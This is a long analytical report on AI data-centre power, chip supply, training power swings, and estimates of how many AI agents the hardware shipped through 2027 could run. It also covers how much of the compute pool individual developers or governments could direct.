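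1,000,000,000 / (1,944 × 1.14) ≈ 451,000 GPUs.

That is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The overhead factor could be anywhere from 1.00 to 1.35, which gives 381,000 to 514,000 GPUs. The grid connection has to be larger than one gigawatt because it also supplies cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that total power at peak is 1.2 times IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for most others.

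OpenAI has published its capacity only in gigawatts. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gave 0.2 for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. Epoch AI reads these as year-end figures for IT power and assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling:

| End of year | Power (GW) | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 70,000 to 140,000 | All A100s at the low end, all H100s at the high end |
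| 2024 | 0.6 | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | Epoch AI's model, with 90% interval |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | Epoch AI's model, with 90% interval |

A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending gives 506,000 for 2024 and 1.64 million for 2025, so the 2025 figure is more reliable. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures refer to the power of whole sites. If they do, the 2025 figure falls to just over a million.

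Friar points out that revenue and power grew at about the same rate over those two years, and argues that more compute would have brought in more customers. The figures fit that claim, but they would look much the same if OpenAI had rented more chips as demand rose.

Power is a rough guide to compute because chips differ so much in efficiency. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), with the last column calculated from the two before it:

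| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Abilene (OpenAI) | Nvidia Blackwell | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Lake Mariner (Anthropic) | Google TPUv7 | 210 | 293,000 | 1,400 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | Huawei Ascend | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

New Carlisle, the Project Rainier campus in Indiana, was the largest operating site by power in November 2026, but Abilene had a quarter more compute. Record compute at a single site has also grown faster than record power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI finds that the compute record has doubled every seven. Those rates imply that compute per megawatt rose by about 43 per cent a year.

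### Which runs out first?

Electricity sets the limit when a developer has more chips than it can power, as when a site has chips ready but no grid connection. This can last a long time. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* that grid connections and new transmission can take years. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the United States has enough electricity overall but has difficulty getting it to the right places.

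Many developers have responded by generating their own electricity. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes how xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. Some of the largest campuses proposed in 2025 would run entirely off the grid, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). But turbines have become scarce too. By July 2026 GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Data centres are only some of the customers in that backlog, but developers who want a large GE Vernova turbine now have to wait in the same queue.

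The case that chips are the tighter limit rests mainly on cost. Ostrovsky argues that operators who are prepared to pay for chips can probably pay for power. Abilene cost about $31.2 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, or $6.2 billion a year if spread over five years. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, with another 30 per cent for cooling and other loads, running the site at full power would cost about $750 million a year. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total annual cost by only about a tenth, whereas leaving the finished site without power for a year would waste most of the $6.2 billion.

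Large sites kept getting power in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene rose from 421 to 824 megawatts between 28 October and 1 November, although about half of the increase came from a revision to its records. The estimate for New Carlisle rose by 127 megawatts in an update on 19 October. Meanwhile, chip rental prices rose through the autumn, and Huxiu identified chip production as the tightest limit from 2026.

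Idle chips don't necessarily indicate a power shortage. At the end of 2025, 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents had probably been sold but were not yet running. That estimate is based on an assumed installation time, which chips would need even at a site with ample power. The spare servers that brokers were offering in late 2026 already had power but had no work to run.

Developers can't always get power sooner by paying more, however. For a developer that didn't reserve a grid connection or turbines several years ago, power may be the limit in 2028 even if chips are plentiful by then. That developer would do best to buy the chips that do the most work per watt, whereas one short of chips would want the most work per chip.

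An operator short of power can also cap each chip below its maximum power draw. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster of about 100 megawatts in which engineers capped each GPU at 1,020 watts. At that cap, a rack stayed within its power budget about 70 per cent of the time.

### Why training makes power swing

In a large training run, thousands of GPUs work in step, first calculating and then exchanging results. Each GPU draws close to its maximum power while calculating, then falls towards its idle level while waiting for the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power use drops by about 80 per cent almost instantaneously. If 100,000 H100s, each rated at 700 watts, paused together, demand would fall by 56 megawatts within milliseconds and soon jump back.

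Chips used for serving don't all change power together. Suppose that the same 100,000 chips switched between the same two power levels, but in groups of 72 that switched independently. If each group spent half its time at each level, the swings would mostly cancel out, and total demand would typically vary by less than one megawatt. Serving demand still rises and falls over hours as usage changes through the day, but this is slow enough for power stations to adjust. NVIDIA says generators need between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase.

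*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports measurements of the power swings in a real training job and tests of ways to remove them. Most of the energy in the swings lay between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines naturally oscillate at less than about 1 cycle per second, and neighbouring generators can oscillate against each other at 1 to 2.5. A load that pulses at one of these rates can cause an oscillation that grows with each pulse.

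Choukse and colleagues also warn of damage to turbine shafts, but the critical frequencies they list for shafts start at 7 cycles per second. The main rhythm they measured is slower than that, so it threatens the grid more directly than the shafts, although abrupt changes in power also contain higher frequencies. They cite an incident in January 2019, when a faulty generating unit in Florida set off oscillations of about 200 megawatts that stopped only when operators disconnected the unit. The oscillations caused no serious disruption, but the power drawn by a large training job could swing by more than 200 megawatts.

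They compare three remedies:

- **Filler work in software.** A program called Firefly watches each GPU and starts pointless matrix multiplications whenever activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5 per cent but tied up many ordinary processor cores, and a fault in the filler could crash the training job.
- **A power floor in the chip.** The GB200 can hold its own consumption above a set minimum and limit how fast it changes. With the floor at 90 per cent of rated power, a simulation based on the measured job used 10.5 per cent more energy.
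- **Batteries or capacitors in the rack.** These charge while the GPUs wait and discharge while they calculate, so they waste little energy. They cost more, and would have to be very large to cover the start and end of a run.

The power floor alone can't satisfy a strict utility. GPUs can briefly exceed their rated power by 10 per cent, so even with a 90 per cent floor their consumption can vary by 20 per cent of the rating. A utility that allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts would reject that much variation. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend combining energy storage in the rack with controls on the GPU.

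Filler work wastes energy but takes no capacity from other uses, because the site already needs a connection large enough for the peaks. Storage can free capacity. If a run draws 100 megawatts for 80 per cent of each cycle and 20 megawatts for the rest, it averages 84 megawatts. With ideal storage, it could run on an 84-megawatt supply, and the other 16 megawatts could power about 7,000 GB300s for serving.

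The filler could in principle be useful work, such as batch inference. Choukse and colleagues found this unattractive because saving and restoring the filler job's state would delay the smoothing and slow the training.

Newer results suggest that the swings are manageable. The software smoother in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* completely removed the training pulses on a cluster spanning a region. *EasyRider* describes a rack power supply that spreads each change in power over 30 seconds or more without modifying the training software. Smoothing adds to the cost of a large run but probably won't prevent one.

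### Where each use can go

Training doesn't need to be near users, so a developer can put it wherever there is land and power. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the American electricity research institute EPRI, describes new capacity emerging outside established data-centre markets for this reason, particularly for large training centres. Batch reasoning can be located just as freely.

Quick replies gain something from being close to users, but usually not much. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 4,000-kilometre trip across the United States and back takes at least 40 ms. Allowing for indirect routes, 60 ms is a fair estimate. This table compares that delay with the time various jobs take, using illustrative deadlines for voice and robots:

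| Job | Time without the delay | Added by 60 ms per round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Coding session of 43 turns at 60 tokens/s | About 8 minutes | 0.5% |
| 444-token reply at 60 tokens/s after a 1-second wait | 8.4 seconds | 0.7% |
| 444-token reply at 1,000 tokens/s after a 0.2-second wait | 0.64 seconds | 9% |
| Start of a voice reply | 0.3 seconds | 20% |
| Robot's correction to a movement | 0.05 seconds | 120% |

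For ordinary chat and coding agents, a site across the continent is almost as good as one nearby. Distance matters for voice, robots and the fastest chips, because network delay makes up more of the wait when a model answers faster.

Serving is also easier to divide among sites. Many models are small enough to fit on one rack of 72 GB300s, which needs about 160 kilowatts. A site with only 20 megawatts of IT power could run about 125 such racks and serve users independently of any other site. A large pretraining run can't easily use such a site because its chips work in step. Epoch AI describes inference as naturally suited to spread-out power supplies. When large power connections are scarce, a developer might keep them for training and serve users from many smaller sites, even though location matters least for training.

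### Giving way at peak times

Grids must be able to meet the year's highest demand, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid could meet 76 gigawatts of new demand if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25 per cent, all at peak times. That cut is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year or running at half power for 44.

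A developer should be glad to accept occasional power cuts in return for an earlier connection, because their cost looks low compared with that of waiting. For Abilene, the cuts would cost about $16 million, or 0.25 per cent of the annual capital cost, whereas a one-year delay with the chips already installed would waste up to $6.2 billion. Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, found that data centres and utilities both wanted such deals in June 2026 but still lacked common operating rules.

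In September Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia launched an alliance to promote flexible data centres, with 18 initial members (Sivaram, 2026, *Data centers can be good citizens*). *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) lists several ways for a site to draw less from the grid, including moving computing work, discharging batteries and running its own generators. Only moving work takes chips away from anyone. A site that uses batteries or generators can keep every use going, so a contract for flexible power doesn't have to reduce computing.

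Emerald AI has worked with Nvidia, EPRI, National Grid and the cloud company Nebius to test software in Britain that automatically reduces a data centre's power use when electricity demand peaks. Nvidia's *Blowing Off Steam* gives the example of half-time in a 2021 football match between England and Germany, when millions of people switched on their kettles and demand rose by about a gigawatt. In the test, the software cut back lower-priority jobs and protected high-priority work.

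Suppose a site with one gigawatt of IT power, split evenly between research and serving, has to cut 250 megawatts for three hours. If serving has priority, research loses half its power, enough to run about 113,000 GB300s. Small experiments could pause, but a pretraining run that uses the whole research half would have to pause entirely or continue at lower power. Grid peaks often come on hot afternoons, when serving is also busy, so research could lose chips to serving at the same time as its power is cut.

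### How much power by 2030?

AI data centres worldwide could draw about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI estimated this capacity by multiplying the rated power of all the AI chips sold by 2.5 to account for everything else that uses power on a site. Actual consumption was lower because some chips were idle or not yet installed.

Epoch AI, working with EPRI, earlier judged that more than 100 gigawatts worldwide was plausible by 2030, with over 50 in the United States. In July 2026 Ostrovsky wrote that the United States alone could reach 100 gigawatts if the trend continued. EPRI also raised its forecast for American data centres of all kinds by 60 per cent, and now expects them to use 9 to 17 per cent of the country's electricity in 2030, up from 4 to 5 per cent. That range is roughly 380 to 790 terawatt-hours a year, or an average of 43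 to 90 gigawatts.

The two forecasts agree only at the top of EPRI's range. If 100 gigawatts of AI capacity ran at 70 per cent on average, it would use about 610 terawatt-hours a year. Even EPRI's highest scenario would then leave 180 terawatt-hours for all other data centres. EPRI also cautions against treating announced projects as a forecast of peak demand, because sites fill up gradually and may supply some of their own power.

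For a single training run, Epoch AI and EPRI forecast 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. The power a run needs is

power = training compute / (operations per joule × duration).

In the forecast, each year training compute grows four- to fivefold, the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by 40 per cent and runs lengthen by 10 to 20 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, power grows by 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8-fold a year, compared with a historical rate of 2.2-fold. S&P Global reports that the largest runs used about 100 to 150 megawatts when the forecast came out, and would use 1 to 2 gigawatts in 2028 on the projected path to 2030.

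The forecast's assumption about training compute already looks doubtful for at least one developer, Anthropic. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which 100,000 H100s could perform in about 47 days on roughly 145 megawatts of IT power. The forecast implies closer to 300 megawatts for the largest runs of 2026. Other developers may well have trained larger models, and a company could use more power to finish a run sooner. But better algorithms have let Anthropic improve its models without the growth in final training runs that the forecast projects.

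Construction plans also fall short of the trend for single sites. If the record for power at one site kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts, it would reach about 4.1 gigawatts by mid-2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site by then to be Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2.3 gigawatts. It counts only projects already under construction, so a larger one could still appear.

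A developer that wanted more power than one site could supply would have to link several sites. Google DeepMind has already trained models across more than one campus, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they try training across such distances.

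## How many AI agents could the hardware run at once?

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. Any estimate of this kind is a product of three numbers:

agents at once = chips × share of chips running inference × agents per chip.

Factory output determines the number of chips, regardless of which models run on them. The share running inference depends on how much training developers do and how fast they promise to reply, because fast services need spare chips for bursts of requests. The number of agents per chip varies most, depending on the size of the model, the length of each agent's context and how fast each agent writes.

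Memory capacity sets an upper limit on the number of agents that a rack can hold:

(memory − weights) / KV cache per agent.

A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, of which Kimi K2.6's weights take up half a terabyte. A coding session of 142,000 tokens needs about 5 gigabytes of cache, so the rack has room for about 4,000 sessions, or 56 per GPU. With contexts of 8,000 tokens, it has room for about 1,000 sessions per GPU.

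The faster each agent has to write, the fewer the rack can run at once, because for every new token it has to reread the cache of each agent that is writing. If its memory is full and all the agents are writing, reading everything once takes 36 milliseconds at peak bandwidth, so no agent gets more than 28 tokens per second. At the 30 per cent bandwidth efficiency and 5 ms delay that Epoch AI fitted to benchmark runs, each gets about 8. Speculative decoding can raise those speeds up to threefold without reducing the number of agents, and agents waiting for a tool leave more bandwidth for the others because their caches take up memory but don't need to be read.

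Context length alone can change the number of agents the hardware could run fortyfold. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could serve about 570 million simultaneous users with 8,000-token inputs, but only 14 million with 128,000-token inputs, if each user gets at least 35 tokens per second. The chips could run more than 14 million real agents at the longer length because agents reuse most of their input.

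A larger model has more weights to read and usually needs more arithmetic for each token. With a smaller model, an operator can run more agents on the same hardware or run them faster. Artificial Analysis originally set its speed tiers for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 20 to 180 tokens per second, while the tiers it announced for gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller model, ranged from 100 to 2,000.

### Epoch AI's estimate

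These figures come from Jason Li's *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and Li and Bye both summarise. Li started with projected shipments of HBM from 2025 to 2027, because the supply of HBM limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90 per cent of HBM by value in 2025, so total HBM supply is a good guide to how many of these chips can be built.

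Li converted the projected memory into a number of GB300-equivalent GPUs, then multiplied by the number of agents that one such GPU can run. One agent is one session running continuously in a tool such as Claude Code or Codex. The results for the five models in the study range from 30–60 million agents for Claude Fable 5 to 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Li and Bye also convert the results into numbers of full-time workers. An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week and a full-time employee about 40, so each agent supplies the hours of 4.2 workers. The most capable models would therefore supply the hours of 140 million to 700 million workers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro the hours of 8 billion. Stewart gives the upper figure for the most capable models as 720 million, a difference that looks like rounding.

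The factor of 4.2 holds only if there is enough work to keep every agent busy around the clock. If demand peaks at 1.7 times its daily average, as in the Microsoft traffic described earlier, a fleet that is fully used at the peak averages about 99 hours of work per agent each week. Each agent then supplies the hours of only 2.5 workers, unless overnight jobs keep the idle agents busy.

The hardware total behind the estimate can be worked out roughly. Nvidia reported 57.5 agents per GPU for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the GB300, as Wccftech notes. If Li used that density, 1.9 billion agents imply about 33 million GPUs. The table shows how many agents the same 33 million could run at other densities, including those from the AgentX runs that vLLM's developers published:

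| Model and basis | Agents per GPU | Agents on 33 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentPerf, about 30 tokens/s | 57.5 | 1.9 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentX, 58 tokens/s | 21 | 700 million |
| Kimi K3, AgentX, similar speed | 3 | 100 million |
| Claude Fable 5, Epoch AI's estimate | 0.9 to 1.8 | 30 to 60 million |

The 1.9 billion figure therefore assumes slow agents. With longer sessions and about twice the speed, the same chips can run little more than a third as many agents on the same model. The result for Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model, falls within Epoch AI's range for the most capable models. This offers some reassurance about that range, since Epoch AI says it knows little about the design of closed models such as Claude, and any estimate of how many of them fit on a GPU therefore involves guesswork.

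A total of 33 million GPUs over three years looks plausible. JPMorgan forecast in June that nearly 40 million AI chips would ship in 2026 and 2027 combined. A more recent forecast of 34.5 million in 2027 alone appears in 中财网's *AI智能体引爆CPU存储需求 2027年加速器出货量大幅上调* (2026), a Chinese financial news item that doesn't name the forecaster. Many of the chips in these forecasts will have less memory than a GB300, so each would count as less than one GB300-equivalent.

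### What sharing the pool does to the ceiling

Epoch AI's totals assume that every chip runs agents, which leaves nothing for training. This table scales them down for smaller shares of the hardware:

| Share of hardware running agents | Agents, most capable models | Equivalent full-time workers | Agents, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 to 34 million | 28 to 144 million | 380 million |
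| 50% | 15 to 85 million | 70 to 360 million | 950 million |
| 80% | 24 to 136 million | 112 to 576 million | 1.5 billion |
| 100% | 30 to 170 million | 140 to 720 million | 1.9 billion |

Li and Bye say that agents could easily work more hours than the roughly 100 million American knowledge workers combined, but this depends on the share of hardware used. For the most capable models, the claim holds across the whole range if agents use all the hardware, and only in the upper part if they use a fifth of it.

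OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on serving in 2025, and Anthropic spent less than a third in the first half of 2026. Neither figure is the share of chips running agents, because some serving is ordinary chat, and the research budget covers researchers' own coding agents and the attempts generated for reinforcement learning. Agents seem to be taking over serving, at least for businesses. According to vLLM, OpenAI reported in June that Codex produced 64 per cent of the output tokens that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined.

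Chips still waiting to be installed further reduce the maximum number of agents. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If HBM shipments grew at that rate, the last quarter of 2027 would account for 22 per cent of the three-year total, and the last two quarters for 39 per cent. If installation takes three to six months, about 60 to 80 per cent of the hardware would be running at the end of 2027.

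Money may limit the number of agents before the chips do. Li and Bye calculate that if 20 per cent of the compute, a share they call conservative, served paying users at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. This range is consistent with the estimate of 30 to 60 million agents for Fable 5. Twenty per cent of those is 6 to 12 million, and each would bring in about $440,000 a year, or $50 for every hour it ran.

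Leading developers' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate would reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. That sum would pay for 2.3 million agents running nonstop at $440,000 a year each, and they would need only 4 to 8 per cent of the hardware. For agents on such a model to use even a fifth of it, customers would have to spend far more than the trend implies, or prices would have to fall.

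Prices will probably fall, but estimates of how fast vary widely. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI find that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped 47 per cent a quarter over three years, Stewart reports. If the price of running these agents fell that fast for the five quarters to the end of 2027, the projected $2.6 to $5.3 trillion in revenue would shrink to about $0.1 to $0.2 trillion. At the slower rate in Zhu's index, 0.73 log points (about 52 per cent) a year, it would still be $1.0 to $2.1 trillion. The projection is therefore a useful measure of how much demand would have to grow, but a poor forecast of sales.

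### Is there enough electricity?

A gigawatt of IT power can run about 451,000 GB300s, so 33 million GPUs need 73 gigawatts, or between 88 and 103 gigawatts with cooling and other building loads. AI data centres worldwide could draw only about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI and EPRI had considered it plausible that they would pass 100 gigawatts by 2030. The chips could be ready two years or more before there is enough power to run them all.

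Nvidia's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt would give a much lower power requirement of 31 gigawatts for 1.9 billion agents. But Nvidia's figure covers only what the GPUs and their memory drew in the test by Artificial Analysis, about 940 watts per GPU, compared with about 2,200 watts of IT power per GPU at full load. The lower wattage is closer to what the chips themselves would consume, but a developer booking a grid connection has to plan for the higher one.

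The 73 gigawatts also depends on the guess about density, the number of agents each GPU can run. Forkast gives 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second, or about 86 per GPU. If Li used that density, the same 1.9 billion agents would need 22 million GPUs and 49 gigawatts of IT power. Later chips add uncertainty, because Nvidia's Rubin should run more agents per watt than the GB300.

The 33 million GPUs need the same power supply whether they run 1.9 billion agents or 30 million, so running more capable models on them wouldn't ease the power shortage. At full load, each DeepSeek agent uses about 39 watts of IT power, while an agent on one of the most capable models uses 0.4 to 2.4 kilowatts.

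Li and Bye acknowledge that data-centre construction could delay the hardware. If developers had only 60 gigawatts of site power for this hardware at the end of 2027, they could run 58 to 68 per cent of the chips, enough for 1.1 to 1.3 billion DeepSeek agents. Many of the chips without power would be the ones still waiting for a building, so the reductions for power and installation delay overlap and shouldn't be multiplied together.

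### Why capacity grew faster than arithmetic

In the year Li studied, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Li measured the capacity to run agents with the Inference Performance Index, which includes memory and communication as well as arithmetic. An agent's long context puts most of its load on memory, so a chip with more memory and faster links can run many more agents even if its arithmetic is only slightly faster.

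More memory can greatly increase how many tokens each GPU produces. Nvidia's GB300 rack has 50 per cent more HBM per GPU than its GB200 rack, though the memory is no faster. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that, in tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the GB300 produced 6,182 tokens per second per GPU against the GB200's 2,189, or 2.83 times as many, when each user received 27 tokens per second. The extra memory made room for a way of spreading the work across the rack that didn't fit on the GB200. The gap was smaller at other speeds per user.

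Linking more GPUs together also frees memory on each one, because they share a single copy of the model's weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion weights take up about 800 gigabytes at four bits each. A server with eight H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes of HBM, which leaves 41 gigabytes per GPU for the agents' caches. A GB300 rack spreads the weights over 72 GPUs, which leaves 276 gigabytes on each. In these setups, each GB300 GPU has nearly seven times the H200's cache space but about 2.5 times its arithmetic speed.

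Li expects growth in capacity to slow. Much of the recent rise came from newer chips taking over from older ones, and that can't continue at the same pace. Suppose, with invented but realistic numbers, that a new chip runs four times as many agents as an old one for the same amount of arithmetic. A stock with 75 units of arithmetic in old chips and 25 in new ones has an agent capacity of

75 + 4 × 25 = 175.

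A year later, arithmetic has grown 2.6-fold to 260 units, with all the growth coming from new chips. Capacity is then 75 + 4 × 185 = 815, or 4.7 times what it was. If arithmetic grows 2.6-fold again the next year, capacity rises only 3.0-fold, because new chips already made up most of the stock. The year after that, the same growth in arithmetic raises capacity 2.7-fold.

Another chip generation as different as the last one would restart the process. Over several years, though, arithmetic capacity should determine how fast the number of agents can grow, because memory bandwidth has been growing faster and should gradually stop being the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that arithmetic capacity has been growing 3.4-fold a year, but that growth may slow. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions are growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. They also find hints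 of a further slowdown, which could just be a lull between chip generations.

### What one large project takes

A single research project can now use thousands of agents. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, about as much time as 420 people work in a year or one agent running nonstop would work in a century.

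If the hardware each OpenAI agent needed fell within Epoch AI's range for the most capable models, 10,000 agents would have used 2,000 to 11,000 GB300s. Those GPUs would draw 4 to 24 megawatts of IT power and equal 5,000 to 28,000 H100s, at most 1.6 per cent of OpenAI's H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At $8.92 an hour, the early December rent for a B200, the GPU time would cost $1.5 million to $8.6 million. That excludes the model's training and any additional GPU time used for earlier attempts.

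For a company of that size, the work took a small share of the chip pool for less than four days. The same number of agent-hours could instead have covered 6.6 million typical coding sessions, each lasting about 8 minutes at 60 tokens per second. Running a hundred such projects at once would need 200,000 to 1.1 million GB300s, and the upper figure is more than OpenAI's total 2025 stock. When one project of this kind succeeds, a developer has a strong reason to start many more, and those projects compete with customers for the same memory.

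### Agents, hours and useful work

The hours that agents work are a poor measure of how much they get done. Kelly Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, according to its *Publications* page. A hundred million agents below that standard could still be extremely useful, but they wouldn't be equivalent to a hundred million extra employees.

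An agent's speed relative to a human also varies by task. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, reached a much lower total in March, 6.8 million digital employees. It argues that they could match 68 to 680 million people at writing code and documents, because they work 10 to 100 times as fast. In tasks that involve clicking through ordinary desktop software, they are no faster than people and often slower, because they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

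Developers can also choose between many slow agents and fewer fast ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about superintelligent AI, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies by the end of 2027 on 6 per cent of its compute. Each would think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second, mostly on specialised inference chips. These copies would finish a long chain of dependent steps much sooner than 20 million agents running at ordinary speed, although the company would look far weaker if judged only by its number of agents. In a project like the Navier–Stokes one, extra agents help only as long as there are separate ideas to try.

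Counting tokens instead of agents doesn't solve the problem. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion. Downing (2026) points out in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that most of the agents' tokens came from rereading text they had already processed. Token use can also rise because each task takes more tokens, as Zhu found with reasoning models.

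Completed tasks would be a better measure, but the results have to be checked. At the densities above, about 17 GPUs could run either 1,000 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro or, at best, about 30 on Fable 5. Suppose that on some hard job each agent makes one attempt an hour, and that DeepSeek succeeds 5 per cent of the time and Fable 80 per cent. The DeepSeek agents would then produce 50 good results an hour and the Fable agents 24. If software can check the results, as it can with a formal mathematical proof, the DeepSeek agents are the better use of the chips. If an expert has to spend 15 minutes checking each attempt, each good result takes five hours of checking with DeepSeek and about 19 minutes with Fable.

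## What changes when one actor controls the pool?

An actor that takes over more of the shared pool can run roughly proportionally more AI, but the world's supply of chips doesn't grow. The world totals for agents assume that every accelerator runs agents, which nobody had the power to order in 2026. How much of the pool one actor could direct depends on who owns the chips, who rents them and who decides what they run.

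### Owners, tenants and governments

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Google alone held about a quarter, or about five million H100-equivalents. But all of these companies except Meta rent some of their compute to others. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside developers as well as companies that use Gemini.

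Estimates of who uses the chips therefore look quite different. Epoch AI published these figures for the end of 2025 in September 2026. The last column divides each median by the 16 million H100-equivalents that were running if installation takes one quarter:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
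| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the total. If installation takes two quarters, only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, and the five developers used 51 per cent. Epoch AI's conclusion that they probably used less than half therefore depends on fairly quick installation. Epoch AI thinks much of the rest went to smaller developers, companies serving open-weight models, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations.

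OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use, so their control lasts only as long as their leases. They have even less control over the chips that cloud companies use to serve their models. Epoch AI notes that since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from serving its models, which weakens the case for counting the chips Microsoft uses for this as OpenAI's.

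Governments have authority over the chips on their territory, whoever rents them. Of the compute sold since 2022, 72 per cent has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 商傳媒's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

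Few of these machines belong to governments. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance had risen rapidly, while the shares of governments and universities fell. A government that wanted to direct the pool would have to use law, contracts or seizure.

### The controller's ceiling

The most AI that one controller can run at once is

controller's ceiling = share of the pool × share given to inference × world ceiling.

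A developer with 11 per cent of the pool, as OpenAI had, that gave 40 per cent of its share to serving could run at most 4.4 per cent (0.11 × 0.40) of the agents the whole pool could support. The hardware shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents on the most capable models, so the developer's limit would be 1.3 to 7.5 million.

The same calculation works for larger controllers. This table assumes that each one's share of the pool stays where it was at the end of 2025. The last three rows are hypothetical, because nobody directs all of those chips:

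| Controller | Share of pool | Agents with 40% on inference | Agents with 100% on inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | 1.3 to 7.5 million | 3.3 to 19 million |
| All chips in China | 10% | 1.2 to 6.8 million | 3 to 17 million |
| The five developers together | 38% | 4.6 to 26 million | 11 to 65 million |
| All chips in the United States | 72% | 8.6 to 49 million | 22 to 122 million |

The shares measure arithmetic speed, but the number of agents an actor can run depends more on memory. An actor with newer chips could therefore run more agents than you would expect from its share, and an actor with many older chips could run fewer. China's figures are probably too high for this reason.

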